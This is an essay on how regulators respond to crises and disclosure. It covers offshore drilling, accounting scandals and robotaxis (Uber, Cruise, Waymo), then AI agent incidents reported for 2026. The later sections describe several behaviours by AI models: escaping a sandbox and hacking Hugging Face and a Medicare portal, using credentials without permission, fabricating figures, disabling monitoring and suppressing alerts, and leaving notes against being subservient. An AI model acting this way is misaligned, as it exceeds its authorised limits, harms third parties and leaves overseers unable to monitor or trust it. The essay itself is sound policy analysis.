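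*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Edward Balleisen, 2014) lists several factors that seem to affect whether a crisis leads to real or cosmetic reform. They include how much work the government had already put into a reform that others had blocked, whether there were obvious villains and victims, whether people felt that the same thing could happen to them, and whether several crises came in succession. The paper lists Deepwater Horizon, with a question mark, as a case of limited or cosmetic change.

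His list fits these three cases quite well. BP was as obvious a villain as Enron. But when Enron collapsed, Levitt's blocked reform was less than two years old, and WorldCom's confession came just as the Senate's bill needed support. Campaigners for the right to know could point to their state laws, and the leak at Institute showed Americans that a chemical plant could endanger them too. No similar disaster followed Deepwater Horizon, and the reforms pending in Congress when the rig exploded were mostly about collecting royalties. With only three cases, the fit could easily be coincidence.

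If repeated events matter this much, a series of published near misses might persuade legislators that an accident was no fluke, as WorldCom and Institute did. It might also give them time to improve their proposals, as Balleisen thinks repeated crises do. The likely result would be more and better regulation. Advocates of openness might be happy with that, but some developers would not.

Jonathan Wiener, another of the book's editors, suggested in *Recalibrating Risk* (2014) that an accident may seem more scandalous in a safer society because people are less used to accidents. The quiet decades before 2010 probably made the Gulf spill more shocking, but the shock still lasted less than a year.

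Balleisen and colleagues recommend that governments set up permanent bodies of experts to investigate crises and propose reforms, as the NTSB does for plane crashes. Such a body would not have to wait for companies to volunteer information. It would also have staff and powers on the day of a disaster, while a new commission would still need to be set up. By the time the presidential commission on the Gulf spill reported in January 2011, the public was losing interest.

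### Strict in a crisis, weaker later

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012), John Coffee of Columbia Law School offers an explanation for why so many of these laws pass after disasters and are later weakened. He argues that banks usually get their way because they are few and well funded, while investors are numerous and scattered, and each has too little at stake to organise. After a crash, an ambitious politician can win support by taking up the investors' cause, and a strict law passes. The public then loses interest while the banks stay engaged. Regulators write the detailed rules timidly and enforce them half-heartedly, and eventually legislators cut the law back. Coffee calls this pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

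Coffee is partly replying to critics like Romano, who think that laws passed after crashes are usually bad and that legislators should wait. He accepts that these laws often contain mistakes, but says the mistakes usually disappear quickly once the industry regains its influence. He thinks that if Congress waited for calm, it would pass nothing, because the industry is strongest then.

Romano expects roughly the opposite of the second half of Coffee's account. She thinks each crisis adds rules that are very hard to remove, so regulation keeps growing and its mistakes accumulate.

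Neither pattern fits all three cases. The offshore rules were strict at first and were then waived and revised, much as Coffee would predict, though elections seem to have determined the timing. Small companies were exempted from some provisions of Sarbanes-Oxley, but the law otherwise lasted, which gives Romano some support. The Toxics Release Inventory survived an attempt to weaken it, perhaps because journalists and campaigners were using it by then and would have noticed its absence. Disclosure laws may therefore be harder to weaken than safety rules, because the people who use the information want to keep it.

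Coffee's theory also implies that a law that is too strict when it passes may be about right later, once lobbyists have weakened it. Suppose legislators think a dangerous industry needs 30 inspections a year, but expect lobbyists to win back a third of whatever the law requires. They should require 45, which is 50% more than the danger justifies. Ten years later, the requirement might be down to about 30. If the lobbyists fail, the country is left with 15 unnecessary inspections a year, and Romano's complaint would be justified.

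This suggests a limit on what openness could achieve. A company that publishes its near misses might convince legislators that 30 inspections are enough, when they would otherwise have guessed 40. But they would still raise that number by half if they expected the industry to lobby the rule away once attention had moved on, and they can't judge the likelihood of that from a record of near misses.

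## Self-driving cars: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Self-driving cars allow a closer comparison than oil wells and company accounts. Uber, Cruise and Waymo tested similar technology on American streets within a few years of one another. Cruise and Waymo also had the same state regulator, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which on 30 September 2021 gave both companies permits to charge for their services (California DMV, 2021). Two years later the DMV suspended Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, after a collision that Cruise had not fully disclosed to regulators. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes detailed safety data and has kept expanding. The difference in openness may explain the different outcomes, but these facts alone don't establish that.

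### Uber in Arizona

Uber moved its test cars to Arizona in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company would not apply for a testing permit. The permit would have required Uber to report crashes and times when a human had to take over. Arizona had no such reporting requirements, and its governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed Uber "with open arms and wide open roads".

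On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid false alarms. The company relied on the operator to intervene, but she was looking at her phone.

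In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, Uber's cars were in 37 crashes while driving themselves, although in 33 of these another vehicle hit the Uber. A few days before she died, an Uber manager emailed executives to warn that the cars were having too many accidents.

Eight days after the crash, Ducey suspended Uber's testing but did not restrict other companies. That December, Waymo began a paid taxi service in the Phoenix suburbs. The NTSB listed Arizona's weak oversight as a contributing factor in the crash and recommended that the state make companies submit safety plans before testing. Arizona's response was narrow, perhaps too narrow, even though Uber had disclosed little beforehand. Ducey had promoted the industry, which gave him a reason to treat the crash as one company's failure.

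The crash may have harmed the industry more in Congress. A Senate bill that would have let companies deploy many more self-driving cars stalled in 2018, but several senators had objected to it before Herzberg died. In December 2020, Uber sold its self-driving business, which was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

### What Cruise showed its regulators

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. According to Cruise, its car classified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her. She survived with severe injuries.

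Cruise briefed regulators the next day and tried to play them a 45-second video that included the dragging, but SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that a poor internet connection hampered playback. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Staff preferred to let the "video speak for itself", according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Fortune (2024) describes. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that some employees already knew about the dragging and had not told the colleagues who gave the briefings. Cruise also showed journalists an incomplete video, because its leaders were preoccupied with making clear that a human driver had hit the woman first.

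The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Luu's condensed version of the law firm's report, one of the DMV's complaints was that the video it saw had ended before the dragging. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency.

ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* notes that Quinn Emanuel did not find enough evidence to establish that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. But Cruise and GM were both the firm's clients, and the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's report did not cover GM's internal discussions. Smith also noted that Cruise mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. Cruise had left it out of its two earlier reports. In November 2024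 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

Cruise's fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small amount compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on the company since 2016. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 to the Justice Department and $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which licenses taxi services. The commission could have imposed a penalty of up to $1.5 million, and Cruise had first offered it $75,000, according to Fortune (2024).

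Losing the permits did more damage to Cruise. It stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. By the summer of 2024 it was testing again in other states with people behind the wheel. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work that December, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business.

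### Crash reports without mileage

Cruise had to file those reports with NHTSA under the Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required named companies to report certain crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, which are designed to do all the driving, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises. A crash is reportable only if the system was on during the crash or at some point in the 30 seconds before it.

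NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025. The table compares the main requirements, based on NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) and the agency's explanation of the changes.

| Type of crash | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, or the crash involves a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
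| An airbag deploys | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report within five days | Report within five days, for automated systems only |
| Any other crash of an automated vehicle | Report the next month | Report the next month if damage exceeds $1,000, the automated vehicle hit something, or no other vehicle was involved |

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. NHTSA expects companies to spend about 19,200 hours a year on reports, down from about 31,300. Consumer Reports (2025) objected that the new version of the order dropped some useful reports and did little about companies that report too few crashes. NHTSA reviewed the order again in 2026 and kept it unchanged.

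Companies had argued that a one-day deadline leads to inaccurate reports, which seems plausible. But a longer deadline would not have solved Cruise's problem, since some of its employees knew about the dragging within a day.

The lack of exposure data is a more serious weakness. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to say how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so the federal reports alone cannot show whether a company has many crashes because its vehicles drive badly or because they drive a lot.

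NHTSA adds that a company whose cars record and transmit more data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, has asked NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, also says the lack of mileage figures makes the data less useful, although it says so while complaining about the burden of reporting.

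### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crash rate with an estimated rate for human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
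| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo produced these figures itself, but outsiders can check much of the work. The crashes come from its reports to NHTSA, and it lists which ones it counted, though the mileage is harder to verify. Its researchers have also published the method in academic journals, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

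The human benchmark involves some judgement. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the estimated reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would fall from 82 percent to about 74 percent, which is still large. The benchmark also varies by city, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Two companies with the same crash rate could therefore differ greatly in safety if they drove in different cities.

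The data is still too limited to conclude much about deaths alone. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so only about three deaths would be expected if humans had driven Waymo's miles.

### Recalls and a freeway ban

Waymo's cars do well on average, but they have repeatedly failed in particular ways. In late 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a software update because they had passed stopped school buses. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that violations continued after the recall, and NHTSA is now examining whether the update failed. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car hit a child near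 a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the child's injuries were minor.

Waymo's cars had the most trouble on freeways. In May 2026 they drove into active construction zones. The company paused freeway rides, reported more than a dozen such incidents to NHTSA in a recall report, and later resumed the service. In early November three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic. Starting 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. A DMV spokesman said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that cars had kept entering construction zones despite the restrictions and fixes that followed the May incidents.

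Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in other states as well. It issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, a problem Waymo was still working to fix. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand.

The cars hit nothing in the construction zones and nobody was hurt, so these near misses do not appear in Waymo's crash rates. The Standing General Order does not cover them either, because it applies only to crashes. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways. A regulator who relied on Waymo's published figures would have seen an excellent record and missed the danger to road workers.

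The DMV's restriction seems proportionate because it applied to the roads where the failures had happened and followed a milder response that had not worked. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo could still carry passengers on other streets and test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. To resume its freeway service, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

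### Did openness save Waymo?

Before the October 2023 collision, both companies were publishing favourable safety figures. That April, Cruise announced that its cars had been in 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers in their first million driverless miles, but this did not protect the company after the October collision. Waymo has not always been open either. In 2022 it sued to stop the DMV from releasing parts of its permit application, including information about how it handled crashes, and a judge ruled in its favour.

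The two companies also differed in ways unrelated to disclosure. Cruise's car had made a woman's injuries worse by dragging her, which would have alarmed the public however promptly Cruise explained it. Waymo has had no widely reported collision like that. Cruise was also already in trouble with the DMV, which had asked it to halve its fleet in August 2023 after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. Waymo faced no such request. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, counted 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the 7.14 million miles its cars drove to the end of October 2023, compared with 2.80 for human drivers.

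Concealment clearly caused some of the penalties, since NHTSA and the Justice Department punished Cruise for false and incomplete reports. Its effect on the DMV's suspension is harder to measure. The DMV said both that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It learned of the dragging and Cruise's failure to mention it at about the same time, so the timing does not show which mattered more.

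Uber's case suggests that the severity of Cruise's accident could have been enough to get Cruise suspended. Arizona suspended Uber within eight days of Herzberg's death, though nobody had accused the company of hiding how she died. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first day, the DMV might have suspended it sooner.

Honesty would probably have shortened Cruise's suspension. Cruise recalled its cars in November 2023 to correct how they behaved after a collision, but it still had not regained its driverless permit when GM gave up on robotaxis 13 months later. Regulators can test a software fix more easily than they can decide whether to trust a company again. The long delay after the recall is the best evidence in the case that concealment harmed Cruise, although Cruise also chose to restart slowly, and nobody knows how quickly the DMV would have restored the permit if the company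 had been honest.

Funding probably determined which company lasted. Waymo raised $5.6 billion from Alphabet and other investors in October 2024, two months before GM stopped funding Cruise. GM was also paying for a costly move to electric cars, while Alphabet earned enough from advertising to wait many years for a profit. Uber sold its expensive self-driving business even though it had no concealment scandal, so Cruise might have closed eventually even if its staff had told regulators everything.

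Waymo's openness may still have helped. Its published figures gave officials and journalists a way to distinguish it from Cruise, and in March 2024 California let it expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula. But regulators could already see its crash reports, and they had permitted it to operate before most of its current data existed. One surviving company and two failed ones are too few cases to separate the effect of openness from other explanations.

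### A penalty for one company

The suspension of Cruise was probably proportionate. It was reversible, and Cruise could still test in California with safety drivers. If Cruise's figures were right, replacing its cars with human drivers may have led to slightly more crashes. But the DMV had good reason to doubt what Cruise told it, and the car's behaviour after the collision was plainly dangerous.

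A ban on all driverless cars would have been much harder to justify. Waymo has driven about 264 million miles since October 2023. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had roughly 800 more crashes with injuries at the benchmark rate. This assumes that Waymo's figures are accurate and that people would have made all the same journeys by car, so the true number could be much lower. Even so, the ban would have failed the cost test. It would also have failed the scope test, because it would have punished Waymo for Cruise's software and silence.

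California instead let Waymo grow. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports that the DMV approved a much larger area in November 2025, including the whole Bay Area and nearly all of Southern California. The state did tighten its rules for every company in April 2026, two and a half years after the collision. Police can now cite companies for their cars' traffic violations, and companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. The same rules, which the industry's trade association welcomed, also opened the state's roads to heavy driverless trucks.

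Federal policy has also moved in both directions. In June 2026 NHTSA dropped its requirement that fully automated vehicles have a manual brake pedal, as Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports. A month later, in response to mishaps, the Trump administration was drafting new rules on how self-driving cars should operate on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

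The permit system may explain California's restraint better than anyone's openness does. The DMV licenses each company separately, so once it decided to act against Cruise, it could do so within a day, without a new law and without affecting Waymo. If there had been no permit to suspend, angry residents would have had to turn to the legislature, and legislatures mostly write rules that apply to every company.

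## OpenAI's agent incidents and California's response

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into another company's servers. California could not respond by suspending a permit, as it had with Cruise, because developers don't need one to test an AI model. The state had an AI law, SB 53, but it turned out not to cover the break-in. Over the next four months, California's officials decided what else to do while OpenAI kept publishing new details.

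### The break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. It kept them in an isolated test environment and switched off some of their safeguards so that the results would reflect their full ability. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they reasoned that it might have the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack a real company.

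Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July.

At first OpenAI saw the break-in mainly as a security problem. By September it had concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies because the task was hard. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the break-in the most severe activity of its kind that OpenAI had found. If the models' tendency to cheat caused the break-in, a stronger test environment would contain that tendency but not remove it.

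OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, as Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026). In May, agents began using a server in the company's test systems to exchange messages, according to OpenAI's technical report, published in August. In early July, agents compromised the same server and caused an outage.

OpenAI published these small failures only after the large one. It had warned for years that AI could carry out cyberattacks, so people could have known about the general risk, but not that OpenAI's agents were already misusing its test systems. California's response is therefore better evidence of what happens when a company discloses a lot after something has gone wrong. It cannot show how the state would treat a company that had disclosed its near misses beforehand.

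### A disclosure law that did not apply

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to KQED, the law requires developers to tell the state only about incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. At a hearing in August, a state official said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. By September he was saying that Governor Newsom should have accepted his original, tougher bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

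Officials therefore depended on what Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to reveal. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. On 6 August, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company, according to an Associated Press story on SHOOTonline.

That month California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the break-in. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

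On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, although it had lobbied against the law the year before. It wanted the state to make developers monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who thought such rules could create a "moat" around established developers but might still be necessary. OpenAI had itself told Newsom in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs and young ones often could not.

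OpenAI can hardly call a rule an overreaction if it asked for that rule itself. Its smaller competitors still could.

### More incidents, and an order from the governor

In early September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. The company then published a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment, along with six cases of it. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026).

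None of the six incidents was as serious as the break-in at Hugging Face. In one, an unreleased model left notes on 27 occasions telling itself not to be subservient to humans. Another model told its future self to be transparent only if asked. A third used exposed credentials without permission to look for earnings figures for a California county, failed to find them, and made some up.

These reports are unusually frank and alarming. The headline of Forlini's article quoted the phrase "obligation to be subservient", the kind of dramatic detail that Kasperson and colleagues would expect to amplify a risk. Readers had to get well into the article to learn that an OpenAI researcher considered the notes relatively infrequent.

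On 18 September, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Newsom had responded to alarm over rogue AI by reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The report came only a day after Forlini's article on the six cases, so those cases probably did not prompt the order.

In the order, Newsom told state agencies to speed up work on two recently signed laws. One sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and the other creates a public register of AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, long before the break-in. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's safety laws and to explore how a dangerous model could be shut down.

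OpenAI continued to disclose incidents, reporting in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable the monitoring meant to catch them.

### Company leaders' warnings in court

On 12 November four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under California's law against unfair business practices. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face break-in and lists other incidents, including a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. It then discusses statements by the companies' leaders.

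Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said there was about a 25 percent chance that the future of AI would go "really, really badly". Two days before the suit, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. The nonprofits write that the companies are "not wrong" about the danger and must therefore be stopped.

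A developer can usually dispute a critic's estimate of the danger, but to answer this suit it might have to dispute an estimate by its own chief executive. Some of these warnings were also required, because a company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about serious risks. Anthropic could have faced a different lawsuit if it had left this one out.

The nonprofits are suing Google too, although in July it had disclosed no escapes like OpenAI's. Their case is mostly against the development of frontier AI in general, so a company's record of openness makes little difference to it.

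The suit is also not a government decision, but if a court gave the nonprofits what they want, the result would probably be stricter than anything California's officials have proposed.

### The attorney general's complaint

Bonta filed his own suit on 16 November, against OpenAI alone. In his announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), he said the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

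Eight other states had sued OpenAI on 14 October, and many of their claims echoed earlier ones against Meta, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Those states mainly alleged that ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults. Vinyas (2026) points out in *Vinyas's Shortform* that where most of these suits mention rogue agents, the victims are mainly ChatGPT's users. For Bonta, the victims are the owners of the systems that the agents attacked and the public at large.

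California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. Bonta rejects talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. He argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames OpenAI's decisions, whereas the participants in Jungherr and colleagues' experiment turned against AI itself.

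Much of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI. He cites nearly a decade of its warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as a sign that it understood the danger. The complaint also relies on OpenAI's October report about disabled monitoring and on a November research paper in which the company found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Critics of Ford used its analysis of fuel leaks similarly.

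But OpenAI's reassurances may do it more legal damage than its admissions. Bonta says the company assured the public that it tested under strict control and constant oversight, and he calls such statements misleading. A frank report of a failure can prove that the failure happened but is hard to portray as deception. If OpenAI had said before July that its test environments might not contain its agents, Bonta could still have called the tests reckless, but he would have had a weaker case that the company misled anyone.

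In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a model without safeguards that the company's published safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. Nobody can judge how bad this is without knowing how much testing OpenAI did. Eighty losses of control would be one in a thousand over 80,000 test sessions, or one in a million over 80 million. Even the lower rate might be unacceptable if one loss of control can lead to an attack on a hospital.

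OpenAI gave this figure to an official, who used it against the company. Unlike a pilot who reports to NASA, OpenAI had no protection against this. Its lawyers may well advise it to say less next time.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of thwarting his investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

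OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models had done. It had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations and created its disclosure framework (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Pusateri also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

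Both accounts of OpenAI's openness could be true, because it may have published a great deal and then given investigators little else. In aviation and nuclear power, by contrast, regulators learn much more than the public does. Giving investigators so little would be normal for a company that expects a lawsuit, but not for one that wants officials to trust it. No court has yet tested the accusation that OpenAI stonewalled the investigation, but Vinyas argues that if the accusation is true, it is hard to believe that the company's public statements about transparency were made in good faith.

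OpenAI has a point about being singled out, since Anthropic and Meta have also described models that went beyond their instructions, and Meta's model hacked another company too. But Bonta may have started with OpenAI because its agents attacked on a large scale and because he already knew the company well from reaching an agreement over its conversion to a for-profit business.

The size of the penalties Bonta wants would depend on how a court counted violations. He is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and the complaint names two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two would owe a total of $400,000. If it counted a million misled customers, they would owe $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the practices and a judge to order the company to change them, though Vinyas finds the requested order rather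 vague.

### The November standards

Two days after Bonta sued, Newsom released the recommendations he had ordered in September. The table compares the main ones with what happened at Hugging Face, using the descriptions in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

| Recommendation | Fit with the break-in |
|---|---|
| State safety standards, with independent testing during training, development and deployment | Close: the agents escaped during an internal test |
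| Wider reporting of safety incidents | Close: SB 53 did not require a report |
| Shutdown plans, and a state power to order a shutdown in an emergency | Partial: OpenAI did not realise for days what its agents were doing |
| A power to cap AI that designs its own successors | Weak: the agents were taking a hacking test |

Independent testing and wider reporting address real gaps. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the safeguards on its released products would have detected the attack as unsafe. A rule requiring developers to monitor internal tests as carefully as products would therefore have addressed the cause directly, and it would resemble what OpenAI requested in August. The rule would be expensive. OpenAI has said that its own new controls caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

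The shutdown power would help only if the state heard about an emergency in time. The attack on Hugging Face was over in less than three days, while SB 53 normally gives developers 15 days to report. Even a one-day deadline would not have helped if the day was counted from when OpenAI discovered the problem, because Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by then. Better monitoring by OpenAI would probably help more than a state power to order a shutdown.

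The cap on self-improving AI fails the scope test as a response to this incident. Officials seem to have used the attention to propose a rule against a different danger, as Birkland's work on focusing events would predict. The cap may still be a good idea, since the state can have good reasons to prevent a disaster before it happens. But the state should defend the cap with evidence about self-improving AI, and the break-in provides almost none.

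It is also unclear how many companies the standards would cover. Newsom's office says all AI companies must follow them. If that included a ten-person company adapting a small model to sort invoices, the rules would apply far more widely than the known escapes justify, since those have involved models from some of the largest developers. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and a similar limit would mostly solve this problem.

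The proposals are strict, but so far most of them fit the problem. It is too early to apply the other two tests of overreaction. Without detailed requirements, nobody can estimate what the standards would cost or how many attacks they would prevent, and there is no law yet to reverse. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide how much of the plan survives.

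### What California was reacting to

OpenAI's disclosures helped the attorney general. Its technical report revealed the missed warnings, its October report revealed that agents could disable monitoring, and the figure of more than 80 came from its answers to investigators. If OpenAI had kept all this to itself, Bonta would have had much less to put in his complaint.

Even if OpenAI's disclosures gave Bonta evidence for his lawsuit, they may not be why he sued. Hugging Face had itself announced the attack, so OpenAI could not have hidden it by staying silent, though silence might have delayed anyone finding out whose models were responsible. Bonta opened his investigation in August, before OpenAI's disclosures of September and October. If disclosure alone provoked lawsuits, Anthropic and Meta should have been at similar risk, but his suit names neither.

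The gaps in OpenAI's disclosure explain more of what is in the complaint. Bonta's claim of deception depends on the difference between what OpenAI told the public about its tests and what was happening in them. The alleged stonewalling came too late to have caused the investigation, but it may have hastened the suit, which Bonta filed about seven weeks after announcing the subpoena, because an investigator who is getting useful answers has a reason to wait for more. The wiki episode had also shown officials that outsiders might find incidents before OpenAI mentioned them. Still, the evidence that OpenAI withheld important details comes mainly from Bonta, who is suing the company.

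The break-ins and unsafe tests would probably have provoked an investigation and some new rules whatever OpenAI said about them. Bonta also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, and that part of his case depends on the conduct itself, not on how the company described it. The break-in revived proposals from 2024, when Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut models down.

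Some critics thought the incident deserved a much harsher response. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told KQED that a foreign state that did the same thing deliberately would probably have faced an indictment or sanctions. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode compared OpenAI with a lettuce supplier that was withdrawing its produce indefinitely while federal officials investigated a possible link to an outbreak of illness. By that standard, California's response has been mild, because the state has not stopped OpenAI from testing its models.

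The break-in therefore seems to have caused the response, while OpenAI's disclosures and the gaps in them affected the form it took. Bonta probably would not have sued only because a model left itself defiant notes. He might well have sued over the Hugging Face attack even if OpenAI had never published the notes, although he might have had to treat the attack as an isolated failure. Without the disclosures, Newsom's office, which cites "dozens of recent incidents" in support of the new standards, would also have had fewer examples.

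Other developers might publish less because OpenAI's reports ended up in a complaint, or they might give investigators more because Bonta accused OpenAI of withholding details. The case does not show which approach would work better, since no developer has yet had an incident on this scale and given the state everything it asked for.

If Bonta's suit forces OpenAI to hand over internal records, the court could compare them with what the company published and told investigators. Evidence that OpenAI withheld little of importance would weaken the argument that incomplete disclosure provoked the suit. Getting the records could take years, and OpenAI may settle first.

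## Responses in Australia and Washington to AI incidents and warnings

In September 2026, OpenAI told the Australian government that nearly three months earlier one of its agents had broken into a website belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent had done little damage, but by November ministers were planning a new regulator and considering a new crime. In Washington, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models in June, before either was known to have caused an accident.

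### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public products, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and texts that a minister released to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from a national health institute and failed. It then hacked into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data.

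The agent found a way to run instructions on the server without a password. It read parts of the portal's internal files and created a small file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw personal information or kept its access. The portal was one of at least four Australian government websites that OpenAI's technology had breached.

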